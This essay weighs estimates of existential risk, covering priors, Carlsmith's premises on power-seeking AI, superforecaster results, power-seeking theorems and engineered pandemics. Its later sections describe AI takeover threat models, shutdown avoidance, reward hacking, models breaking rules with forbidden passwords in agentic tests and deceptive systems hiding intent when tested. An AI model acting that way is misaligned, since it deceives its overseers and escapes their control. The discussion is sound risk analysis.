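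Chappell is right that the burden of argument applies equally to both sides, but some priors are still better than others. Thorstad had invented a deliberately silly rival to the time of perils, a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols forever. Chappell dismissed it as far less credible without offering evidence, as he was entitled to do. He therefore agrees that some claims start with a very low probability no matter who asserts them. Thorstad accepts that a very low figure would need support too, which is partly why he keeps such figures out of his papers. They still disagree about whether the claim that existential risk is high should start with a very low probability, and neither can settle that by appealing to a default.

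Scott Alexander attacked a cruder default in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The economist Tyler Cowen had written that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology as radical as AI, just as nobody could foresee those of the printing press, and that existential risk from AI is a "distant possibility", like every other future one might imagine. In Alexander's summary, this amounts to reasoning that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it'll be fine. He compares it to the reasoning of doctors early in the covid pandemic who, as he tells it, said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

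Thorstad doesn't commit this fallacy, because he gives reasons for his low prior and, when pressed, a figure above zero. Pessimists can commit it too, by arguing that because nobody knows what AI will do, it will probably be a disaster. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI* pointed out that radical uncertainty about AI's safety ought to make optimists more pessimistic *and* pessimists more optimistic. In the same post, Alexander put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33%. He says he has thought about the question a lot, but showing that Cowen is mistaken doesn't support that number.

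### The same evidence from different starting points

Suppose that several people read the same case for expecting an AI catastrophe this century, and all agree that it has a likelihood ratio of 20. They could still end up almost anywhere:

| Prior | Credence after the evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 2% |
| 1 in 100 | about 17% |
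| 1 in 10 | about 69% |

A reader who starts at 1 in 100 has prior odds of 1 to 99. The evidence multiplies these by 20, giving odds of 20 to 99, or a probability of about 17%, which happens to be Ord's total for all causes. A reader who starts at 1 in a million and applies the same evidence gets about 1 in 50,000, and so will think that 17% is more than 8,000 times too high. Neither has misjudged the evidence, so much of the dispute is about priors, as Thorstad says. But a prior of 1 in a million is hard to defend. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that the chance of a flaw in the reasoning behind such a tiny number may be much larger than the number itself.

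Enough evidence would make these readers' estimates converge. Four independent arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 20, would raise an estimate from 1 in a million to about 14%. But arguments about AI risk are rarely independent. Several depend on the assumption that advanced AI systems will pursue long-term goals, and a reader who doubts this should discount all of them.

*Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the available evidence barely discriminates between optimistic and pessimistic accounts of AI. Both can fit everything that has happened so far, and if they do, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and everyone keeps their prior. Some events could even widen the disagreement. If a new model found many security flaws, for example, one side might see a new danger and the other a chance to fix the flaws. A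 commenter objected that strong evidence is common, and that people arguing about AI constantly appeal to checkable facts about algorithms, economics and politics. The author replied that more data doesn't help unless the rival accounts predict different data.

That answer is correct, but the essay mostly assumes that the accounts predict the same data. People who expect AI systems to resist correction should predict different results from safety tests than people who expect them to stay obedient. And if the essay were right, it would count against Ord as well as Thorstad, because Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for AI would be little more than his prior.

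One experiment fits the idea that priors matter a great deal. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes a project with 22 generalist forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity over the next century. In April and May 2023 they spent a lot of time considering the other side's arguments. Dylan Matthews, who covered the study for Vox, noted that their beliefs didn't change much, so a lack of information or of contact with other views can't be the main reason they disagree. Different priors would explain this, but so would ordinary stubbornness, and 22 people is a small sample. According to Matthews, the worried participants compared superhuman AI to the arrival of a superhuman alien species, and anyone who starts from that comparison will naturally think that the burden of proof lies on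 optimists.

### What could fix a prior

The obvious place to look for a better prior is humanity's record of survival. A standard rule, due to the mathematician Laplace, turns such a record into a probability. If a disaster has failed to happen in $n$ periods, the chance that it happens at least once in the next $m$ is

$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

Humanity has survived for about 2,000 centuries, which gives a risk of about 1 in 2,000 for the next one. But if the count starts in 1945, because nuclear weapons gave people new ways to destroy themselves, the record covers only about eight decades, and the same method gives a risk of 10/19, or 53%, for the next ten. Nobody should believe that figure, which mostly reflects how short the record is. Still, a sceptic who prefers 1 in 2,000 has to argue that the coming century will be like the average past century, which Ord denies.

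Humanity's survival record is also biased, because people can only observe a past in which they survived. IEET's *None Dare Call Them Catastrophes* explains that nobody could find traces of a 20-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth in the last million years, since nobody would be here to look. The clean record is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Thorstad's evidence about other mammals largely avoids this problem, since humans could easily have lived to see diseases wipe out dozens of other species. But that evidence doesn't cover the risks from weapons or AI systems, which other mammals don't build.

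The choice of reference class causes similar trouble. Alexander says an optimist could point to a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture, none of which killed humanity. He answers with about a dozen cases, from *Australopithecus* onwards, in which a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, and says the successor wiped out the predecessor every time. People on LessWrong call this exchange "reference class tennis". Alexander's comparison is the weaker one, because the earlier species didn't design the later ones, and in most cases nobody knows whether the successors killed them. But even the inventions don't support a prior of nearly zero. Laplace's rule gives the next major invention a 1 in 102 chance of killing everyone, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 20 would raise that to Ord's 1 in 6. However, someone who counted ten thousand inventions instead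 of a hundred would start from about 1 in 10,000.

Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) is the most careful attempt to work out a prior. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which produced most of the reports he used. He thinks people who call a claim "too wild" usually have in mind a simple way of looking at it that makes it seem very unlikely. For instance, the claim that a start-up will be the next Google looks unlikely given how other start-ups have done.

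Karnofsky gave a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in human history, but he started with the argument against it. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, there will be tens of millions of centuries, so the prior for any one of them is below 1 in 10 million. He then argued that if people ever establish a lasting galaxy-wide civilisation, they might well do it within the next 100,000 years, which raises the prior for a given century to about 1 in 1,000. He got this ten-thousand-fold increase just by describing the question differently, before considering any details about AI. He accepted that a prior of 1 in 1,000 still left him with a burden of proof. Reaching even 15% from there takes a likelihood ratio of about 180.

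Karnofsky found a narrower claim easier to defend, that people will develop "transformative" AI, AI powerful enough to bring about a radically different future, by 2100. One report estimated the chance of human-level AI from little more than how long and how hard people had tried to build it without yet succeeding. Its best guess was 20% by 2100, with a range of 5–35%. Karnofsky's own figure for transformative AI was about two thirds, and a likelihood ratio of 8 would raise 20% to that figure. In an email that Cowen published on Marginal Revolution as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), Karnofsky said that such work was basically meant to rebut the idea of "a giant burden of proof".

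Karnofsky's essay does rebut that idea, and progress in AI since 2021 has made the arrival of transformative AI look even less extraordinary. But the essay is about when such AI will arrive. Ord's critics mainly dispute how likely humans are to permanently lose control of it, and Karnofsky doesn't propose a prior for that.

Chappell has suggested that superintelligent AI is more likely to arrive in decades that already have astonishing progress and many experts who take the possibility seriously. This is sensible, but it risks double counting. Someone who raises a prior from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 because of recent progress can't count that progress again as evidence. In the table above, that mistake could turn 2% into 17%.

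Karnofsky also objects that some sceptical rules are too general. If people refuse to believe any claim that sounds wild, then anyone who does live in the most important century will reliably conclude that they don't. This is a good objection to a rule that no evidence could overcome, but a poor one to a low prior, because a rule that is wrong about one century in a thousand is usually excellent.

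How specific a claim is should also matter. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* notes that most competitive forecasters start from historical reference classes, because most stories about the future are far too specific to be probable. This counts against any single detailed account of how AI kills everyone, but the claim that some existential catastrophe will happen this century covers all such accounts at once. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* (From the New World, 2024) argues that people are wrong to give every unprecedented disaster at least a 1% chance, because probabilities in large systems often get extremely close to 0 or 1. Its example is that the chance of 20 coins all landing heads is below one in a million. That calculation relies on the tosses being independent, and nobody knows that the steps towards an AI catastrophe are. Even if probabilities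 in large systems often get close to 0 or 1, that gives no general reason to expect 0 rather than 1.

One of the essay's readers raised a better worry. This reader gives a small probability to each of several ways AI could cause doom, adds them up, and wonders whether each one is above zero only because of a general reluctance to say zero. Twenty mutually exclusive scenarios at 0.5% each add up to 10%, so an estimate of that size could come entirely from this reluctance.

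People on the worried side have their own version of Thorstad's argument from rival claims. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, says that survival, not doom, needs many things to go right. In an online exchange about AI goals, another writer asked readers to imagine an Earth-sized planet at the far end of the galaxy. Readers can be confident that its map doesn't look like Earth's, because it could look so many other ways. The writer thought that safe goals are likewise a tiny fraction of the goals an AI could have, so anyone who says that AI "will be fine by default" should have to prove it. The other participant answered that researchers know far too little about the possible goals to say that nearly all of them lead to disaster, and that the argument assumes from the start that AI systems have unbounded goals. The writer conceded that there was a good chance this was correct.

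Counting possibilities only yields a probability if the possibilities are about equally likely. Thorstad's futures aren't, and neither are the goals that companies might train into their AI systems. The word "default" adds to the confusion. When MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) calls extinction "the default outcome" if governments don't halt AI development, it is predicting what will happen without intervention, and that prediction needs evidence beyond the word "default".

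### Where the reversal holds

It makes sense to put the burden of proof on optimists when they are developers who must show that their system is safe. A company that wants to build a very dangerous system shouldn't be allowed to proceed just because nobody has proved that disaster will follow. It chose to create the risk, would keep much of the profit, and knows more about the system than outsiders do. Most of the people it endangers never agreed to the risk. In another online discussion, a commenter rightly separated this burden from the choice of a prior. The commenter accepted that a developer who claims that certain techniques make a dangerous system safe has to prove it, but treated what the history of technology should lead people to expect as a different question.

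Requiring AI companies to prove their systems are safe still takes some evidence, or a reasonable prior, that the danger is credible. But the danger can be credible at a probability far below 10%, so someone who agrees with Thorstad that Ord's figures are inflated could still insist on that proof.

The reversal fails when people use it to produce a figure. One LessWrong commenter argued that anyone who gives AI a 90% chance of killing everyone has to prove it, but that the burden falls on those who dispute a claim of "at least 5%", because nobody understands AI well enough to rule that out. But "at least 5%" is also an estimate, and if nobody understands AI well enough to justify 1%, it is hard to see how anyone could justify 5% as a minimum. The commenter also argued that uncertainty alone is a good enough reason to stop building AI, which may be right.

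Optimists' failure to prove that AI is safe is usually only weak evidence of danger. Suppose that, if advanced AI were safe, researchers would have had a 10% chance of proving it by now, and that they could never prove it if AI were dangerous. The lack of a proof then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, which raises a 1% credence in catastrophe to about 1.1%.

The same arithmetic limits what critics can conclude from weak arguments for catastrophe. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone would have found a much better argument by now if catastrophe were coming, and no chance if it were not. The absence of such an argument would then halve the odds of catastrophe, lowering Ord's estimate from 1 in 6 to 1 in 11. To lower it to 1 in 600, the chance of having found the argument if catastrophe were coming would have to be more than 99%.

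## Replies that took up the evidence behind the figures

Showing that Ord's 1 in 6 is closer to the truth than 1 in 600 requires discussing what AI systems and pathogens could do. Effective altruists have done this most thoroughly for Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI, though several of them argued that his figure is too low. Carlsmith has since conceded part of Thorstad's criticism of the report containing that estimate. Effective altruists have defended Ord's figure for engineered pandemics much less thoroughly, mostly in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum.

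### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith split his catastrophe into six premises about the years up to 2070, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. His 2021 version was:

1. **Possibility (65%).** People will be able to build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems will make plans and will understand what gaining power would do for them.
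2. **Incentives (80%).** People will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. **Alignment difficulty (40%).** It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
4. **High-impact failures (65%).** Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, causing over a trillion dollars of damage between them.
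5. **Disempowerment (40%).** Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
6. **Catastrophe (95%).** That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Multiplying them gives the probability that all six are true:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051$$

Carlsmith's estimate, which gives each premise its own probability, is more useful to a critic than Ord's few pages per risk because the critic can see which number to dispute. The breakdown also limits how much recent progress in AI can change the estimate. That progress mostly bears on whether companies can build the systems Carlsmith describes and want to, and if both were certain, the total would rise to about 10%. Anyone who accepts both premises and still wants a figure far from 10% has to disagree with Carlsmith about the other four.

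Carlsmith told commenters that his low estimate was 0.1% and his high estimate was 40%. The low estimate is below the 1 in 600 (about 0.17%) that Pierson and Gibert suggested for all causes combined, so he evidently didn't think a figure that low was absurd.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Nate Soares of MIRI reviewed the report and thought 5% was far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he put the risk at about 69% using the six premises, and at 77% using a three-premise version that Carlsmith had also supplied. He blamed the gap between his estimates and Carlsmith's partly on the method. Someone who breaks a claim into steps and tries to look reasonably uncertain about each will give most steps something like 50%. Whatever the subject, the answer for $n$ steps then comes out near $1/2^n$, which is 1 in 8 for three steps and 1 in 64 for six.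 Soares calls this the multi-stage fallacy.

His cautionary example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, and put Trump's chances at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who gets through the first two stages probably has some strength the forecaster missed, which will also help him through the rest.

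An example shows how large the error can be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is hard to control. If it is, each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% chance of happening, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. Every step looks 50% likely in advance, so a careless forecaster multiplies the three 50% chances and gets 12.5%. But once the first step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, so the second step is 82% likely and, if that happens too, the third is 89% likely. The correct answer is 36.5%, almost three times as high.

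The fallacy is real, but it probably doesn't explain Carlsmith's 5%. If the number of steps were keeping his estimate low, halving the steps should have raised it a lot, but his three-premise version also comes to about 5%. The same change raises Soares's estimate only from 69% to 77%, which is tiny compared with the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's.

Carlsmith replied that some arguments do have many separate parts. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you should multiply the probabilities. He said the skill is in dividing an argument where the real uncertainties are, and he saw no obvious reason why the difficulty of alignment should be linked to how soon AI arrives. He was more sympathetic to a link between damage and disempowerment. He had been thinking of raising the probability of the disempowerment premise,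 because a world where AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage is more likely to be one where they can take over completely. Doubling that probability to 80% would bring his total estimate to about 10%.

Soares also put numbers on his claim that survival needs many things to go right. In his illustration, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. These aren't his real estimates, but they show how someone could make survival, rather than catastrophe, look unlikely by applying Carlsmith's method to it.

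Carlsmith replied that this depends almost entirely on whether humanity needs *all three*. For example, a less competent research community might still solve an easy problem. The arithmetic supports him, since the chance of survival would be 67.5% if any two of the three were enough and they were independent. Soares's exercise is a good reason to distrust a low figure reached only by multiplying, but it gives no evidence about how many things have to go right.

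The forecaster Eli Lifland thought that Carlsmith's question encourages low answers. Carlsmith asks how likely a catastrophe is, whereas Lifland would ask how likely humanity is to reach a state in which it is reliably safe. People who picture a single AI system going wrong may forget how many developers there could be. If twenty developers each had an independent 5% chance of deploying a system that takes over, the chance that at least one would do so would be 64%.

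Carlsmith agreed that it matters whether humanity reaches a point where nobody deploys such a system, but thought Lifland's question was too broad because it also covered other problems, such as people misusing obedient AI. Carlsmith's premises are already about whether *some* deployed systems will seek power, so a careful reader should have considered every developer, though Lifland may still be right that many readers don't.

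Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, made almost the opposite accusation to Thorstad's. He said that effective altruists habitually publish figures that are too low. Karnofsky, for instance, wrote in 2016 that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, which gives readers the bottom of his range but not the top. Bensinger thinks authors do this to avoid sounding alarmist. Carlsmith agreed that this was a danger, but said that people can also err on the high side out of caution, and that he had tried to do neither. Even if Bensinger is right, the habit shows only that some people privately believe higher numbers, which doesn't answer Thorstad's question of whether they have good grounds for believing them.

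### What the superforecasters said

Nuño Sempere, another forecaster, objected that people around him treated Soares's argument as having debunked the multiplication of steps altogether. He preferred to give the argument some weight while still using the multiplied estimate, and he thought a 70–80% chance of AI catastrophe within our lifetimes was probably wrong. He also suspected that people had spent far more effort looking for arguments for AI risk than against it. One pessimistic commenter conceded that "debunked" was too strong, and that whether catastrophe requires many things to go wrong depends on the details of the problem.

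Another commenter argued that if an AI system has many possible routes to power, humans also have many ways to stop it, and a single obstacle, such as needing a well-equipped laboratory, could block several routes at once. Links between steps can therefore make survival more likely as well as less likely. Soares's side hasn't really answered this point.

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-range questions, to judge Carlsmith's premises. Open Philanthropy paid for the work. Their combined answers appear here beside those of the three people who have come up so far:

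| Premise | Superforecasters | Carlsmith | Lifland | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 80% | 65% | 65% | 85% |
| Incentives | 90% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Alignment difficulty | 58% | 40% | 75% | 90% |
| High-impact failures | 25% | 65% | 90% | 95% |
| Disempowerment | 5% | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| Catastrophe | 40% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| **Product** | **0.2%** | **5%** | **30%** | **69%** |

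The superforecasters gave the first three premises a higher combined probability than Carlsmith did (42% against 21%), but gave the last three a much lower one (0.5% against 25%). They found it quite likely that people will build systems that are hard to align, and very unlikely that those systems will then take over. Some of the gap may reflect a different definition of existential catastrophe rather than a different forecast, since their 40% for the last premise suggests that many of them wouldn't count even permanent disempowerment as one. If Carlsmith's 95% replaced that 40%, their product for all six premises would be 0.5%.

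When asked directly for the probability that all six premises are true, the superforecasters said 1%, five times the product of their separate answers. The difference may not be a mistake, since a group's combined answers to separate questions don't have to multiply to its combined answer for the whole, but Soares could fairly cite it as a sign that multiplying had pushed the number down. The superforecasters also gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, and a 6% chance that, if it came by then, it would get out of control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply a 2.4% chance of such a catastrophe, though over a longer period and a broader set of scenarios than the six premises cover.

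Carlsmith moved his estimate only slightly towards the forecasters'. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he wasn't sure how far to trust their skill over such long periods, and he had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people think the risk is lower. His doubt about long periods is reasonable, but it is harder to assess whether he allowed enough for disagreement, since a forecaster could claim to have done so with almost any amount of it.

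Soares and Carlsmith offered some evidence about the disputed later premises, mostly by analogy. Soares expected that even covid, which cost around ten trillion dollars, would not lead governments to ban the riskiest virus research, and he concluded that the world would waste an AI warning too. Carlsmith pointed to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, much smaller disasters that provoked a strong reaction against nuclear power. Both analogies are fair, but they support opposite conclusions, and neither justifies a figure of 95% or 5% for disempowerment.

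### From useful power to a bid for power

Carlsmith's premises about alignment difficulty and high-impact failures both lean on *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different goals would have reason to seek power as a means to them. Thorstad objected in 2023 that Carlsmith had defended too weak a version. More power would help almost any agent get what it wants, even a toddler or a toad, but toddlers and toads don't try to disempower humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

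- **Goal Realization.** Certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Proving Goal Realization therefore leaves most of the argument still to be made. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines agents with randomly chosen desires and finds that rationality biases them towards certain choices, such as those that leave less to chance. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds some bias towards keeping options open, but argues that disempowering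 humans could reduce an AI's options by leaving it with fewer agents to deal with.

The gap between usefulness and pursuit is easy to see in a small calculation. Suppose an AI system values a successful takeover at $S$, a failed one at $F$ and continued cooperation with humans at $C$, where $S > C > F$. If it maximises expected value, it will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success $p$ satisfies

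$$p > \frac{C-F}{S-F}$$

If $S$ is 100, $C$ is 60 and $F$ is 0, the system needs a better than 60% chance of success to attempt a takeover. If cooperation gets it 95, it needs a better than 95% chance. If it cares enough about people that a takeover is worth less to it than cooperation, it won't try at any odds. More power might help the system achieve its other goals in all of these cases.

In an online exchange, a critic accused Carlsmith's 2021 report of ignoring the calculation. Carlsmith pointed to its section on controlling an AI system's circumstances. A business owner can safely hire Bob, who only wants money for himself, because Bob has no access to the company's bank account and would probably get caught if he stole. Similar safeguards could work on AI systems if security keeps up with their abilities. The critic withdrew the accusation and apologised.

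But Carlsmith also called his discussion of instrumental convergence "one of the weakest parts" of the report. He had argued that a system that misbehaves in some situations would probably seek power in some situations, but catastrophe requires it to seek power in the situations it will *actually meet*. As he had also said in a separate response to Thorstad, showing that it would do so requires a much broader assessment of how hard it will be to control AI systems' goals, abilities and circumstances. He thinks the report listed difficulties here but gave no direct argument.

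Carlsmith now makes a narrower claim. If a system could take over very easily, by many routes, he thinks something close to the classic argument applies. For weaker systems he sees no clean argument, only a list of problems that become more worrying as takeover becomes easier. In the calculation above, a very easy takeover means that $p$ is close to 1, so little except the system's own values would hold it back. As a comparison, he notes that few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

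This concession affects the overall estimate. Carlsmith had given a 65% probability to high-impact failures by systems that need only outperform the best humans at some powerful tasks, and many such systems couldn't take over easily. A reader who therefore preferred the superforecasters' 25% for that premise, and kept his other figures, would get an overall estimate of 2%.

The concession only partly vindicates Thorstad, because Carlsmith doesn't need a claim as strong as Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Thorstad asks for an argument that a *wide range* of agents would seek catastrophic power. Carlsmith's fourth premise is only about *some* deployed systems, and if companies deploy millions of them, a rare fault could be enough. But a claim about rare faults needs evidence of how often they occur and whether people would catch them, while with a claim about a wide range of agents, people would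 have known what to expect without knowing much about particular systems.

### Would powerful systems want to?

Most of Thorstad's paper is about whether AI systems will have values that would make a takeover attractive. He accepts that many will be misaligned, meaning they will have goals people don't want them to have. But misalignment can be as minor as valuing green tea slightly too highly. A catastrophe requires a system that has far too little aversion to disempowering people, or that wants something else badly enough to do it anyway.

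The known failures fall well short of this. Researchers rewarded one agent for leaving few visibly dry tomato plants, and it put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see them. Another learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks that these failures depend on very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions and morality too well to behave like this. To illustrate, he told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. It refused, saying that the point was to save lives.

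The model's reassuring answer shows that it could recognise a terrible plan, but is poor evidence about what a much more capable system would *do*. Thorstad's own paper explains that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would have no reason to announce it. A safe system and a deceptive one would both give the reassuring answer, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Safety tests in which models act, instead of just answering questions, are more informative. A tester might give an AI agent a task and access to a password that it isn't supposed to use. Models have broken rules in such tests, and newer models still sometimes do. So understanding a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, which counts against Thorstad's optimism. But using a forbidden password to finish an assigned job is very different from wanting lasting power over people, and a test in a closed environment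 can't show how a system would act if it could really gain such power. Good behaviour is ambiguous too, because some models can tell that they are being tested. At present these results support a weak form of Goal Pursuit but provide little evidence about the catastrophic form.

Thorstad also examines an attempt to prove mathematically that AI systems will seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues modelled an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They defined the power of a state $s$ as roughly how well the agent could expect to do from there:

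$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $R(s)$ is the reward in the current state, and $V^*(s)$ is the most reward the agent can collect from the current state onward, including the current reward. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the reward functions the agent might have. Turner and colleagues proved that, for most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, states with more options have more power. Shutdown is a single state with no exit. If it is one of five places where a patient agent could end up, and the rewards are equally likely to fall in any order, shutdown is the best of the five only a fifth of the time, so avoiding it is optimal under most reward functions.

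Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown isn't the same as wanting to disempower humanity, and that Turner and colleagues only conjectured that agents would go on to gather resources at everyone else's expense. He also asks what would happen if designers replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep and which it can never leave. Dreamland has more options than the outside world, so by the same reasoning most reward functions would favour going there. If that is right, designers have an easy fix. But if it seems absurd, because a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, then counting states reveals little about what agents will do.

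His other objection, the most damaging, is that AI systems don't get their values at random from training, just as he didn't get his at random from his upbringing. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, but with his upbringing he could not easily have ended up with them swapped. In an earlier working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad had challenged such theorems, including one that Soares co-wrote, on five grounds.

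Together these objections show that the theorem can't support a high probability of catastrophe. But they do little to lower Carlsmith's estimate, because he set out to avoid relying on models of agents that maximise a reward. He and Thorstad still disagree about how well training will instil values that hold up when a system could easily take over, and neither has strong evidence about that.

### Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics

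Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks*, searches Ord's chapter on pandemics for an argument supporting the 1 in 30 estimate and finds mostly undisputed facts. Ord describes how the Dutch researcher Ron Fouchier passed H5N1 flu through ferrets until it could spread between mammals, and lists pathogens that have escaped from laboratories. He concludes that even the most secure laboratories aren't safe enough for pathogens that could cause a pandemic on the scale of the 1918 flu "or worse". A pandemic on the 1918 scale would not be an existential catastrophe, so the argument depends on the words "or worse". Thorstad notes that a thousand-page study of such research, which the US government commissioned in 2014, modelled at most 80 million deaths, about 1% of the world's population.

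Ord also suggests that states might build a pathogen that threatens everyone as a deterrent. Thorstad replies that this claim needs more than a sentence of support, especially since states already have nuclear weapons, which they can aim. On terrorism, Ord's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that killed people with nerve gas and, he says, wanted to destroy humanity. Thorstad disputes that it had this aim, and adds that even a real wish to kill everyone would establish only a motive, whereas Ord needs to show that such people will soon have the means.

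Ord argues that deaths from biological attacks may follow a power law, a distribution in which rare events are so much larger than typical ones that a short record can badly understate the danger. Thorstad answers that the most favourable published estimate based on a power law is still orders of magnitude below Ord's.

Baum recommends splitting the probability in two, which here means estimating the chance of an engineered pandemic this century and the chance that such a pandemic would permanently wreck civilisation. Ord gives neither number in the passages that Thorstad quotes. If 1 in 10 engineered pandemics would permanently wreck civilisation, Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 requires a 1 in 3 chance of an engineered pandemic this century. If only 1 in 100 would do so, the risk would be 1 in 100 even if a pandemic were certain.

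### The forum's replies

The most upvoted reply came from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. Thorstad had doubted Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000 for *natural* pandemics, saying that nobody thinks 10,000 reruns of covid would include an existential catastrophe. Byrnes called this very misleading because covid killed far fewer than 5% of the people it infected, and the worry is about much deadlier diseases. He would instead imagine 10,000 random natural pandemics and ask how many would kill more than half, or more than 90%, of those infected, and what would happen then.

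Byrnes is right, and Thorstad's comparison is bad. Byrnes's own version still slightly favors either Thorstad or Ord, depending on how often pandemics occur, because Ord's figure covers a century and not one pandemic. If a century contains five natural pandemics, 1 in 10,000 per century means about 1 in 50,000 per pandemic. But Byrnes's point only defends Ord against a poor objection. Vasco Grilo, who had posted Thorstad's essay on the forum, agreed that Byrnes was asking the right questions, but took Thorstad's point to be that Ord hadn't addressed them. In any case, natural pandemics contribute almost nothing to Ord's total.

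Byrnes's other point does bear on Ord's 1 in 30 estimate. Thorstad relies on the failures of the Soviet weapons programme and on experts who see little danger in amateur biology today. Ord's estimate runs into the next century, and amateurs in 2085 may have far more dangerous tools than they have now. The Soviet programme would probably have struggled in the 1980s whether or not the biology of 2085 turns out to be dangerous, so its failures are weak evidence about the later decades.

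This somewhat weakens Thorstad's case for a low prior, but it also makes Ord's figure very hard to check. If the risk doubles every decade, half of the century's risk falls in the last decade and only about 3% in the first five decades combined. People could live through fifty safe years and learn almost nothing about whether 1 in 30 was right. Byrnes accepts that nobody can have direct evidence from 2085 and says people have to do the best they can without it. Grilo thought they could do better, for instance by studying how laboratory accidents have changed as DNA sequencing became cheaper and extending the trend. He also pointed out that vaccines and protective equipment will improve along with the means of attack. He guessed that the risk would rise on balance, but still found Ord's 3% "ad hoc and opaque".

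A commenter with a doctorate in gene technology, Peeter Laas, doubted that a lone attacker could do much damage. He said the Soviet Union stockpiled tonnes of anthrax and smallpox because an effective attack needs a large delivery system, and without one the victims would mostly be the attacker and people nearby. Jeff Kaufman, who works on biosecurity, answered that a contagious pathogen doesn't need such a system because it spreads from person to person. He said a small release could start either a fast pandemic, like a much worse Ebola, that is obvious but very hard to contain, or a slow one, like a much worse HIV, that infects much of the world before anyone falls seriously ill.

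Kaufman gives the best of these replies, because he describes how a small group could reach almost everyone. That answers Laas's objection about delivery, but only for pathogens that spread easily. He doesn't show how likely it is that anyone could make such a pathogen, or whether the survivors would fail to rebuild, and the 1 in 30 estimate depends on both.

Another commenter complained that Thorstad calls Ord's estimate extremely high without offering his own, and should have said that it was far above his prior and that Ord's evidence hadn't changed his mind. Someone else replied that Thorstad had said much the same in other words. Several people also challenged his claim that most biosecurity experts are sceptical, but none of these commenters supplied the missing argument for Ord's estimate of 1 in 30.

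### Does secrecy excuse the gap?

The effective altruists who decline to give Thorstad details of the biological threat have a point. A detailed account of how to make a pathogen that kills nearly everyone could help someone make it, and publishing one could do far more harm than leaving Thorstad unpersuaded.

A refusal to give details is still weak evidence that a strong case exists. Suppose that 90% of people with a strong secret case would refuse, and so would 45% of people with a weak one, who might sincerely believe it to be strong. A refusal would then have a likelihood ratio of 2, raising a listener's credence that there is a strong case from 10% to about 18%. A second refusal from someone who had heard the same rumours would add little.

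A secret argument can also be tested. Governments routinely show classified evidence to a few cleared reviewers. Similarly, a funder could ask biologists who doubt the threat to examine the dangerous details in private, then publish only how far their estimates moved. If those estimates rose a lot, outsiders would have a good reason to raise their own without learning anything dangerous.

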